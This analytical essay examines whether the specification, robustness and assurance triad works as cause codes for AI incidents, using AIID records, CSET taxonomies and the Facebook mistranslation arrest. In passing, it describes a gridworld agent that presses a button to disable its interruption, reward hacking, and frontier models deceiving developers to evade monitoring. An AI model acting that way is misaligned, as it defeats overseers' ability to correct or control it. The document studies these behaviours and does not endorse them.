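# Specification, robustness and assurance as cause codes for AI incidents

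## Cause codes and the three alignment categories

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near-harm. Examples in the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* include a passport photo checker that registered Asian people's eyes as closed and an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian. To keep their records comparable, people who collect or investigate incidents often choose the reason for each one from a fixed list of labels, called cause codes.

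One such list, the triad, came out of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew it up in 2018 to sort research problems. A specification failure means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really wanted. A robustness failure means that the system behaved unsafely because of its inputs or surroundings, or changes in them. An assurance failure means that people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running. Whether these categories also help to explain an accident and prevent the next one depends partly on who is using them.

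### Who wants to know the cause

Database editors work furthest from the event. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection built mainly from news reports, and its editors rarely see anything a journalist did not. McGregor (2021) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the database was built because AI companies, unlike aviation and other mature industries, have no collective record of their failures and so repeat each other's mistakes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, also aim to reduce repeated failures, and trace the design partly to the catalogue of known vulnerabilities that security engineers share. For an editor, a cause code is therefore chiefly a search term, which should let a developer about to release a face-recognition product, for example, find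 earlier failures of the same sort. Editors also need codes that an outsider can assign from a newspaper story.

Reliability engineers inside companies can check the logs and release history and ask the colleague who made the change. They want a code that identifies a part they can repair and a team that can do it. They also count how often each fault occurs, because a fault that recurs every month justifies a budget that a single incident does not.

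Regulators have to assign responsibility, and often have to act before anyone understands the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares what several public bodies ask. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten and other serious incidents within fifteen. The European Commission therefore asks at first only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and companies can leave root causes for the final report. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that has drafted a common reporting framework, asks from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

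Accident investigators reconstruct a single event. Sidhu and colleagues describe a few early attempts to do this for AI. In one, Mylius used language models to propose branches for fault trees, which are diagrams that start from the harm and work backwards through the events that could have caused it. Investigators assign a cause code last, to summarize a detailed reconstruction, and they find a list that allows only one code per incident inconvenient.

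These aims conflict because people who count incidents want few codes that stay the same for years, while people who fix the systems want many codes that change with the technology.

### Trigger, root cause and contributing cause

A driver brakes hard for a dog on a wet road, and the car slides into a parked van. The dog is the trigger, the event that set off the accident. The root cause is the car's bald tyres, the underlying fault that let the trigger do harm. With good tyres, the driver would have stopped in time. The wet road and the garage's failure to check the tyres at the last service were contributing causes. In AI incidents, the trigger is often a change, such as a new release or an altered setting.

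All of these answers are true, but they lead to different repairs. Chasing off the dog protects drivers only briefly. New tyres protect this driver, and a garage that starts checking tyres protects all its customers. Where to stop asking is also partly a choice. An investigator could call the garage's habits the root cause and treat the tyres as a consequence, and an insurer looking for someone to pay may prefer that version. If a form has room for only one code, two careful coders can choose differently without either misreading the facts.

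Two further terms describe how well a list of codes fits. Coverage is the share of incidents in a collection that the codes can describe. Residue is the incidents, or causes within an incident, that no code fits. High coverage is easy to get with vague codes, since a single code for "something went wrong" would cover every incident. Sidhu and colleagues pose as an open problem whether a taxonomy of incidents can be exhaustive, have categories that do not overlap, and still be detailed enough to be informative. Coverage also depends on what the collection includes. The AIID admits alleged harms and near misses, while the AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened. Under California's SB 53, a company must report a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and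 occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

### Three areas of research

Specification, robustness and assurance first appeared as a triad in the opening post of a DeepMind blog, which Vika (2018) announced on 27 September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The opening post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted the problems of technical AI safety into these three areas. Ortega and Maini expected later posts to fit broadly into the areas, and thought them wide enough to sort current and future research. They did not present the areas as a complete list of the ways an AI system can go wrong.

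*Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, adopted the categories from Ortega and Maini. It defined specification as deciding the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system's behavior before and during use. Specification included side effects, fairness and reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers wrote down and the one they meant. Robustness included adaptation to changed environments, worst-case performance and safe exploration, while assurance included interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility. These are all research topics and do not yet describe failures.

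Ortega had already helped to define a two-way version of the split mathematically, in a paper with Leike, Martic and other colleagues (2017). *AI Safety Gridworlds* "introduced" small, board-like test environments for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function R\*, which scores the agent on what the designers want. The paper classifies a problem as one of robustness if R = R\* and one of specification if R ≠ R\*.

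In one of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. To get there it must cross a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. An agent that maximizes R presses the button, but its designers want it to leave the button alone. Because R and R\* differ, Leike and colleagues file interruptibility under specification. Two years later, the ICLR workshop organizers filed the same problem under assurance. The difference hardly matters for organizing a workshop, but it would matter a good deal to someone counting specification failures.

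The coder of a real incident also has no written R\*. The 2017 border was sharp because each gridworld came with one. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that outside a gridworld R\* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for, so after an accident the coder has to work out what that behaviour was.

### From research areas to accident causes

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applied the triad to accidents in two publications, each of which changed the wording. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (CSET, 2021) introduced the three categories to policymakers as a way to group the field's problems. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) then turned them into types of failure, crediting Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind safety team for the framework.

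| | Specification | Robustness | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2019 | Defining the system's purpose | Designing the system to withstand perturbations | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during operation |
| CSET, 2021 | Ensuring that behaviour aligns with the designer's intentions | Guaranteeing operation within safe limits, even in unfamiliar settings | Establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system |
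| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | The system tries to achieve something subtly different from what the designer or operator intended | Abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a malfunction | People cannot adequately monitor or control the system during operation |

Only the definitions in the bottom row describe faults, so only they can serve as cause codes. The 2021 definition of assurance also drops the word "before". Under the 2019 wording, a company that released a system without understanding it had an assurance problem on release day. Read literally, the 2021 definition applies only if people then fail to monitor or control the system in use. However, Arnold and Toner also discuss inadequate testing under assurance, so they use the category more broadly than they define it.

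They claim only that an unexpected failure "often" fits one of the three types. CSET's overview is more explicit about what it leaves out. It covers technical solutions, while other challenges of safe deployment, such as how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators to work with them, are "worthy of substantial attention, but are not covered here". The dispute over residue starts from that sentence. The exclusion is reasonable for an introduction to a research field, but it is a large omission for a list of accident causes, because new systems often run into trouble where they connect to older ones and where people have to use them.

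An invented accident in Arnold and Toner's brief shows that the three categories can miss causes outside the AI system. A power company runs software that starts and stops its plants according to predicted prices. During routine debugging, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a live public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity, so the software shuts down several large plants and the region loses power. Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure, which fits their definition because abnormal input made the system malfunction. But the engineer's slip was the trigger, and whatever allowed test data into a live feed was at least a contributing cause. Neither has a label in the triad. The power company later adds a check for obviously erroneous data, which is the repair one would expect from a robustness code. The code would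 not help the grid operator prevent another slip, which may affect a different customer's software.

In a second scenario, dispatchers watch routing software send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, and do not step in because its odd decisions had always turned out well before. Arnold and Toner count this as an assurance failure. Yet they list untrained or distracted users separately, as a risk factor that makes accidents more likely. A coder can therefore treat the same dispatcher as part of the failure or as part of its background, depending on whether the coder sees a control problem or a training problem. The other risk factors they list are competitive pressure, system complexity, excessive speed and the use of one model in many places. Their example of competitive pressure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which involved no machine learning. Boeing's haste to match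 an Airbus aircraft ended in two crashes.

The triad can be defended as a code for the technical flaw only, with other causes recorded in other fields of the form. This is a fair reading of how CSET's annotators used it in the AI Incident Database (AIID), where the field's name in *CSETv0* limits it to causative factors "within AI system". But the defence holds only if the other fields exist and someone fills them in. If the triad is the only record of cause, a training problem is either left out or coded as an assurance failure, and readers of the totals can't tell which.

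### Where the triad stands now

DeepMind researchers now sort risks differently, into the four areas set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Misuse occurs when a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly, in a broad sense of the word, causes harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes occur when the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks arise among many people, organizations or systems, with no single one at fault. The paper's reference list does not include Ortega and Maini's post.

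The sorting principle has changed along with the names. Shah and colleagues group together risks that call for similar countermeasures, so they first ask whether anyone, human or machine, is acting as an adversary. They add that the result is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave things out. Mistakes, the area most useful to an accident investigator, is the one they develop least. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to deal with such cases, name a few remedies such as staged deployment, and put mistakes outside the paper's scope. That priority is defensible in a paper about severe harm to humanity, but it leaves the investigator of an ordinary blackout with one undivided category.

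The old vocabulary is still partly in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, begins its list of the "classical AI safety framing" of accidents with specification and robustness, but follows them with scalable oversight and safe exploration instead of assurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses assurance more broadly, for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected, which requires specification, design and verification. Assurance in this sense includes specification, which used to be a separate category. A safety engineer who sees the code "assurance failure" today may therefore think that the testing was poor, whereas under CSET's definition it meant that nobody could control the running system.

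In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) arrange the field under risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience, with specification as a step within development. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt them. If they are right, knowing which research problem an incident belongs to will often be of limited use in preventing the next one. It would be more useful to know why a known method was missing, and the reason likely lies among the causes that the three alignment categories leave out.

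When Sidhu and colleagues surveyed incident taxonomies in July 2026, they named two that classify causes: Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a finer set of technical codes made for the AIID, and the causal taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository. They did not list the triad. Theirs is a short workshop paper, and the omission is weak evidence about the triad's merits, though better evidence about its standing in the field. Newer schemes are not necessarily better. MIT's taxonomy records which entity caused the harm, whether it acted intentionally, and when. For the blackout that began with simulated data, a coder could enter a human, unintentionally, after deployment. That would complete every field, but the grid operator still would not know what to change about the feed.

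## How an incident is assigned to specification, robustness or assurance

Annotators have used the triad as cause codes in CSETv0, the first CSET taxonomy for the AIID. The taxonomy is a form with fixed fields that annotators fill in for each incident. When the database launched it in July 2021, a changing group of Georgetown students did the annotation, according to *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021). About a hundred incidents have CSETv0 codes.

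### The field and the procedure

The field "Causative factors within AI system" records which types of failure, if any, describe the incident. The AI Incident Database's definitions of the three types differ slightly from Arnold and Toner's. Specification covers behaviour that "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". Robustness covers "features or changes in its environment" as well as inputs, and assurance still requires that people "could not" adequately monitor or control the system.

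A fourth value, "Unknown/unclear", has no definition. The database has 118 codes for about a hundred incidents, so annotators could choose more than one value per incident. The words "if any" allow for incidents in which the AI system did not fail.

According to the CSETv0 page, two annotators classify each incident independently, reviewers check the result, and a random selection goes through a last quality control before publication. But the same text appears on the pages of the later taxonomy, CSETv1, and in both places it calls the taxonomy "the second edition", so the two-annotator rule may describe only the later work. An earlier AI Incident Database post mentions "several stages of classification review and audit", which confirms that someone checked the first edition's codes but not how many people coded each incident. Neither account explains how annotators settled disagreements,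 and readers see only the final code.

### Incident 72: a greeting and an arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer at a West Bank building site, with a short greeting in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police officers read the translation and arrested him. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*, drawing on the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reports that no Arabic-speaking officer saw the post before the arrest. The bulldozer made the post look more threatening, because attackers had used bulldozers in the past. The police released him after several hours of questioning.

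A spokeswoman confirmed that police had arrested him "on suspicion of incitement", according to Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017). The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'* reports that Israeli security services often monitor Palestinians' social media accounts for threats, and that someone had notified the local officers of this post.

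It is much less clear why the software made the mistake. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager at Facebook, apologized and told Gizmodo that the company had "taken steps to address this particular issue", without explaining what the issue was. Commenters on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, tried to work it out. They identified the caption as a single colloquial word, literally "may He make them spend the morning". They suggested that the software might have swapped a letter and read "slaughter", confused the word with a similar one for "hurt", chosen an obscure dictionary sense ("to attack by morning"), or been trained on too little of the dialect. Ayan's statement does not support any one of these explanations over the others.

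The AI Incident Database's summary on its *Palestinian Facebook users* page gives the Hebrew version as "hurt them", but press reports give that as the English version. The error does not affect the coding, but it is a reminder that the annotators were far removed from the event.

Specification readily fits this incident, because Facebook wanted its software to translate a greeting as a greeting and the software did something else. The annotators entered only this code of the three, as the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 72* shows (the Japanese version of the incident's page, with the codes in English). The field is called "Problem Nature" there, a vaguer name for the same definition. Arnold and Toner explain specification more narrowly, as a problem that starts when a system follows a rule that captures only part of what its designers want. An annotator using the code in that sense would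 need some reason to think that Facebook had set the wrong goal, for example that training treated turning a greeting into a threat as no worse than any other mistake. That may be true, but nothing in the press reports supports it.

The case for robustness depends on the dialect explanation. Annotators who coded the same incident under GMF noted that "presumably" the training data did not represent the dialect adequately. Arnold and Toner classify a similar invented case under robustness, in which a skin cancer app trained mainly on northern European data misses cancers on dark skin. Facebook also knew that its inputs were unusual. Two months before the arrest, Ayan had said, in remarks quoted by Alphr, that the company saw a lot of informal language and slang. The CSETv0 definition requires only that something about the input caused the unsafe behaviour, so the incident could qualify even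 though "good morning" is a very ordinary post.

Assurance is harder to decide, because it depends on whose monitoring counts. Facebook was making around 4.5 billion translations a day, so its staff could not have read them all. But it could hear about errors afterwards, since a Language Log reader noticed a link under the translation inviting people to rate it. The police could also have asked an Arabic speaker. Read strictly, the definition covers a system that people could not monitor, and the reports establish only that nobody did. Yet Arnold and Toner's ambulance scenario counts as an assurance failure even though the dispatchers could have stepped in. An annotator will therefore leave assurance out if they follow the definition, but may well add it if they follow the example.

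"Unknown/unclear" is also defensible because Facebook's statement named no cause, so each of the four values has a fair argument behind it. The published code, specification alone, satisfies the wording. Robustness seems the better choice if the annotator is trying to identify what was wrong with the software, though even that depends on a guess about dialect.

No Arabic speaker read the post, and none of the codes records this. It is probably the most useful fact for preventing another such arrest, because a service that makes billions of translations a day will make some bad ones whatever its engineers do, and one officer with elementary Arabic could have caught this one. The codes also omit the suspicion that the bulldozer aroused and the decision to arrest a man based on an automatic translation.

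The other CSETv0 fields cover harm, sector, developer, location and much else, but not causes outside the AI system, so the triad is the form's only record of cause. For incident 72 the annotators entered the level of autonomy as "High", meaning that no human takes part in carrying out the system's action, and public sector deployment as "No". Both are right for Facebook's software, which shows translations to users without anyone in between. But the police officers decided how to act on the translation, which would be "Low" on the same scale, and the police are part of the public sector. The annotators treated only Facebook's product as the AI system, so the officers' actions fell outside it. An annotator could mention the missing Arabic reader only in the free-text description, where nobody can count it.

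### Where the categories run together

The CSETv0 wording for a specification failure, "did not align with the true intentions", describes nearly every accident, because designers hardly ever intend one. In one of Arnold and Toner's robustness cases, a fleet of driverless taxis mistakes Bruce Springsteen's face on bus advertisements for a nearby pedestrian and brakes, causing thousands of collisions. The designers did not intend the taxis to brake for advertisements, so under the CSETv0 wording this is a specification failure as well. The same argument applies to the other robustness cases in their brief.

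The definition does exclude systems that harm people while doing what their owners want. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of online marketplaces accused of rigging their search rankings to favour their own brands. Such a ranking matches its designer's intentions, although the definition's "etc" leaves open whether a customer's intentions also count. But CSETv0 already covers this distinction in its field for the probable level of intent, where an incident is an "accident" if the harm arose from the system acting in an unexpected way. If the specification code is read broadly, it largely repeats an answer that the annotator has given elsewhere on the form.

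A stricter rule, close to the 2017 gridworld definition, would reserve specification for systems that did well at the goal their designers had set, when the goal itself was wrong. Under this rule, the code for incident 72 would change from specification to robustness. "Attack them" is a bad translation of "good morning" by any measure Facebook is likely to have used to train its software, so the system failed at the goal it was set. The AIID's specification incidents may therefore have little in common with the problems studied in research on specification.

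Arnold and Toner's cases also show how hard it is to separate an unusual input from an incomplete specification. In one, a power company's software runs its turbines to destruction during an unprecedented heat wave because the algorithm doesn't account for wear and tear. In another, navigation apps detect light traffic on side roads near Los Angeles and send drivers onto them, but the roads are empty because a wildfire has forced people to leave. In their brief, Arnold and Toner classify both as specification failures. But a heat wave and a wildfire are also "features or changes in its environment", so the CSETv0 definition of robustness covers them too. In a third case, which they classify under robustness, a windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical plant and the control system keeps reading "safe".

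This sorting would make sense if the annotator asked whether the system misread the situation, or read it correctly and then did the wrong thing. In the windstorm, the system had a false picture of the plant. In the heat wave, it seems to have had accurate data on prices and demand, and pursued profit at the expense of the turbines. The navigation apps are harder to classify this way. They were right that the roads were empty but wrong that the roads were usable, and it is hard to say whether that is a misreading of the roads or a neglect of safety. The distinction would not help much in choosing a repair either. A feed of evacuation notices would have kept the drivers out of the fire whichever code the annotator chose. With the turbines, the company could have added a penalty for wear to the software's objective, or found the problem before the summer by testing the software on five weeks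 of extreme heat.

Assurance differs from the other two categories because poor monitoring rarely harms anyone unless something else goes wrong. The dispatchers' failure to step in mattered only because the routing software was sending ambulances to the wrong hospitals. An assurance failure of this sort is a missing safeguard, so it will usually need a second code for the problem that went uncaught. Annotators can choose several values, but one who picks only the most obvious will tend to leave assurance out. The field's title also makes assurance harder to code, because it refers to factors "within AI system" and the safeguard is often a person.

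In some incidents, though, the lack of control is a property of the machine. Hoffmann describes an investigation by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, which found many crashes in which a car's autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact, too late for any driver to do much. Such a car fits the assurance definition literally, and the code suggests an earlier handover as the repair. If the driver has plenty of time but is looking at a phone, the code is the same under the dispatcher precedent, but the repair is likely to be different. Annotators could separate these cases by applying the words "could not" in the definition strictly, but Arnold and Toner encourage a looser reading with their own example.

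### What can be said for a coarse code

The AIID's annotators usually have little evidence to work from. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, note that incident reports often lack technical detail because developers rarely publish how they built their systems. Even insiders may not know what went wrong, because the logs may be inadequate or destroyed, as the AIID's editors point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors also regard the causal link as partly unknowable, because it depends on what would have happened if the system had behaved differently.

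A finer code requires more of this missing information. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, introduced GMF with incident 72 as their worked example. Annotators can take the system's goal, translation, from the news reports, but for the technical cause they have to rely on similar incidents and expert knowledge of translation software. They mark each code as "known" or "potential", and in the first 41 incidents slightly more than half the codes were "potential". An annotator who knows only that the software misbehaved might reasonably prefer a broader category, which is less likely to be wrong.

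This defence works better for specification than for the triad as a whole, because an annotator can assign specification, in its broad sense, with almost no technical evidence. To decide whether robustness applies to incident 72, the annotator still has to guess whether the cause was a rare dialect or an odd dictionary entry, which is much the same guess that GMF requires. GMF at least lets the annotator mark it as a guess. CSETv0 has an "Unknown/unclear" option but no way to record robustness as a probable cause.

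Coarse codes also stay useful for longer. Facebook announced in August 2017 that it was moving from phrase-based statistical translation to neural networks, and a code for a weakness of the older method would soon have become obsolete. An annotator could apply "robustness" to both methods, and to a language model that translates posts today. GMF has an open list of tags that annotators can extend as the technology changes. That suits an engineer looking for a particular fault, but it complicates comparisons between years, since a tag may be rare in older incidents only because nobody had thought of it yet. The triad has an advantage for following broad trends over a decade, as long as annotators keep interpreting the three words in the same way.

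The AI Incident Database described CSETv0's purpose as informing policymakers about the impacts of AI, and acknowledged that the database "still lacks a rigorous technical taxonomy". Pittaras and McGregor also describe CSET's taxonomy as aiming at broad descriptions of incidents rather than the technical causes of failure. It would be unfair to blame the students who filled in the form for not diagnosing those causes. The criticism applies more to later readers who treat the students' codes as technical diagnoses.

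### The later CSET taxonomy

CSET dropped the causal field from its second edition. The fields listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page include the sector, the type of harm and whether the incident involved a minor, but none covers specification, robustness or assurance. Annotators instead answer yes, no or maybe to whether "the technology" can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome. A yes requires that the system's behaviour was part of the chain of events that led to the harm, and that the harm might not have happened had the system acted differently.

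The answer to this question determines whether an incident is counted. Hoffmann and Frase use it to exclude a 2017 incident in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall. Staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, and the train's AI functions played no part. Incident 72 should be counted, since a correct translation would have given the police no threat to act on. But an annotator who answers yes records only that the software contributed, without recording how it did or what part the officers played.

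Hoffmann and Frase do not say why CSET dropped the field. They had spent a year annotating about a hundred incidents before they settled on the new framework, so they presumably knew the old field's difficulties well. They say they left the manner of the AI's involvement "intentionally" undefined. They argue that many harms involve no system failure, because people misuse AI systems or make mistakes in operating them, and a system that works as intended can still hurt those it affects. A field limited to failures inside the system would be blank in such cases. The AIID's editors add that the developers of CSETv1 wanted above all to identify harm and to reduce variation between annotators. A causal field with unclear boundaries would have served neither aim. These are plausible reasons for the change, but CSET has not given them as its reasons.

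One CSETv1 field, which records any abnormal or atypical operating conditions, is similar to the old robustness code. According to the guidance, it is "most often blank". Most AI incidents may happen under normal conditions, or journalists may seldom report the conditions. Either would make robustness hard to code from news reports.

CSET applied the second edition to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* no longer includes the first edition among the applied taxonomies, although that edition's codes still appear on the page for incident 72.

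CSET has since classified causes using different categories. Hoffmann studied more than 200 AIID incidents, derived six "mechanisms of harm", three intentional and three unintentional, and then tried them on a random sample of 200. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which arises when a working system is used in an unsuitable setting. AI failures include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, so this one category covers most of what the triad divides between specification and robustness. Human oversight, which annotators using the triad had to fit into assurance or leave out, has its own category. Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once. Incident 72 could therefore count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, because the officers arrested a man without asking anyone who could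 read his post.

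## What share of publicly reported incidents the three categories can code

The most direct evidence of how many incidents the three categories can code comes from CSET's annotations. Across about a hundred incidents, the AI Incident Database lists 45 coded as specification, 35 as robustness, 16 as assurance and 22 as "Unknown/unclear". An incident can have several codes, so these counts do not directly give the share that the three categories cover. Estimates for later incidents have to rely on what other researchers recorded under other headings.

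### The first hundred incidents

The number of incidents comes from fields that allow only one answer. The field for lives lost, for example, has 92 entries for "false" and 8 for "true", so there are 100 incidents. If annotators always filled in the causal field and never combined "Unknown/unclear" with another code, 100 − 22 = 78 incidents, or 78 percent, would have at least one of the three codes. Those 78 incidents would have 45 + 35 + 16 = 96 codes in total, 18 more than one each. An incident with two codes accounts for one of the extra 18 and an incident with all three accounts for two, so between 9 and 18 incidents would have more than one code.

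*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that the database offers its data for download, so anyone can test both assumptions record by record. Four of its records are consistent with them. Incident 72, the mistranslated greeting, lists only specification. *Incident 1*, about disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children, lists only "Unknown/unclear". A record about a Knightscope security robot lists only robustness, and one about surgical robots lists both robustness and assurance.

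Four records are weak evidence about a hundred. There is also some reason to doubt the first assumption. The field for level of autonomy has only 91 entries, although "Unclear/unknown" is one of its options, so annotators seem to have left it blank nine times. Nine blanks in the causal field would lower coverage to 69 percent. Without either assumption, coverage could be anywhere from 45 to 96 percent.

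Even a firm 78 percent would measure which codes annotators entered, which can differ from which codes could apply. In the YouTube case, algorithms meant to select suitable children's videos let through unsuitable ones, including a fake cartoon about suicide. The company did not want this result, so the incident fits CSETv0's broad wording for specification. The annotators still chose "Unknown/unclear", presumably because the news reports did not explain why the filter had failed. Some of the 22 unknowns may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than a gap in the three categories.

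The same broad wording also inflates the count of 78. If specification fits almost any accident, that code alone gives little information about an incident. On the same two assumptions, 78 − 45 = 33 incidents have robustness or assurance without specification. The total with robustness or assurance, including those that also have specification, is between 35 (if every assurance incident also has robustness) and 51 (if none does). So between 2 and 18 of the 45 specification incidents have at least one other code, and the remaining 27 to 43 have specification alone. A sceptic who ignores the specification code would put coverage at 35 to 51 percent.

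These figures describe the database as it stood in July 2021. McGregor reports that CSET coded every incident in it at the time, so the hundred are a complete early collection, not a random sample of later incidents. McGregor also warns that much of the original data came from people at partner organizations of the Partnership on AI, the coalition that then ran the database, and that most submitters were in the English-speaking world. Google developed the system in 18 of the hundred. More importantly for the triad, annotators judged 72 of the incidents to be accidents and only four to be deliberate or expected. The triad lists ways in which systems go wrong, so it should code a collection of accidents well, but the database is no longer mostly accidents.

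### A random sample from 2025

Hoffmann's classification of 200 random AIID incidents by six mechanisms of harm can be used to estimate the triad's coverage of a newer collection. Hoffmann linked 89 of the incidents, or 45 percent, to AI failure, the mechanism closest to what the triad describes. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share for the whole database at the time was between roughly 38 and 51 percent. The triad could also be applied more loosely to some of the other five mechanisms, which vary widely in how well they fit.

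Attacks on AI systems fit the three categories best. For example, researchers found that flaws in Tesla's autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Robustness covers such cases because its definition does not depend on who supplies the inputs. But attacks account for little of the real harm in the database, because most of them took place in experiments.

The three categories cannot code incidents in which a system causes harm by design, because nothing inside the system has failed. For example, apps that generate fake nude images of real people, which account for dozens of incidents, do what both their developers and their users want.

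In misuse, only the user intends the harm. Users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with software from the company ElevenLabs. The software copied voices as designed and gave its users what they asked for, which weakens the case for coding this as a specification failure, even though the developer did not want it. Other cases come closer to fitting one of the three categories. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then put those pictures at the top of the results for that phrase. Robustness is a defensible code for this case because the groups had manipulated the inputs.

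Failures of human oversight fit assurance only if the term is read loosely, as Arnold and Toner's ambulance example suggests. The three codes fit some integration harms better than others. Starbucks used an algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer numbers and left employees with erratic hours and incomes. A lenient coder could put this case under specification, where the ICLR workshop had placed side effects. In Chicago, a gunshot detection system sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called for help. None of the three codes describes this harm, which came from how the police spent their time.

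Hoffmann's figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of incidents the triad can code. In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design. If the triad covers neither, and none of the 48 also involved a malfunction, at most 152 incidents remain, or 76 percent. Confirmed cases of misuse and harmful design would lower the limit further. To approach this limit, a coder would have to count nearly every case of inattentive supervision or badly planned deployment as a fault in the AI system, so the 45 percent figure is much more believable.

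### Incidents with generative AI

Coverage falls further when the collection contains only incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) took 499 such incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, a similar public collection. Two researchers coded a random tenth together as training, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They could give each incident more than one cause, or "failure mode", if several applied.

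| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Largest failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection (86), poor training data (25) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), breach of contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about limits (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) |

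The four stage totals add up to 540, more than 499, because some incidents appear at several stages. Each stage total seems to count an incident only once. For example, the five failure modes under development and evaluation add up to 126, but the total for that stage is 118.

The development and evaluation stage covers most of the failures the triad was made for: false output presented as fact (hallucination), safeguards that fail, and systems that misbehave when a user words a request cleverly. Failures at this stage appear in 118 of the 499 generative AI incidents, or 24 percent. That is roughly the largest share the triad can code, provided coders apply it only to faults that arise in building and testing the system. Use-related failures appear in 60 percent of the incidents, and malicious use alone in 40 percent.

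A more generous coder could also count the 25 incidents involving poor training data, which often shows up as biased or unreliable output that the triad can describe. That raises the share to 29 percent. The coder could also count as assurance failures the nine release problems and the 23 cases of improper use, in which someone relied on the system for professional work without checking it properly. That brings the total to 175 incidents, or 35 percent, but the true figure would be lower because some incidents have two of these codes and are counted twice. Problematic data collection fits the triad poorly, because in most of these cases developers gathered personal or copyrighted material on purpose.

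Only a very broad reading of specification failure would include malicious use. The definition covers the operator's intentions as well as the developer's, and in a deepfake scam the system does what its operator, the scammer, intends. Coverage could reach 63 percent if every such scam counted as a specification failure because the developer disapproves of scams.

The 24 percent could also be too high. Hallucination makes up nearly half of the category, and it is unclear where it belongs. A language model that invents a court case may have received an ordinary question, so robustness is a poor fit, and specification fits mainly because it is broad enough to cover many other failures. Without hallucination, 62 to 70 incidents remain, or 12 to 14 percent, depending on how many hallucination incidents also have another code from the same stage.

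However, the method may understate the share of incidents the triad can code. Li and colleagues looked for the issue that "most proximally" contributed to the harm, and the last step before a deepfake does damage is nearly always a person using it. They recorded a failure of safety guardrails in only 13 incidents. A voice generator that copies anyone's voice without asking for consent arguably lacks a safeguard, but news stories about defrauded companies seldom report which requests the software would have refused. Better evidence could allow the triad to code some malicious incidents. It would help less with fake nude images, because where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an openly available model, and the tool's makers wanted it to produce such images.

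### The latest counts

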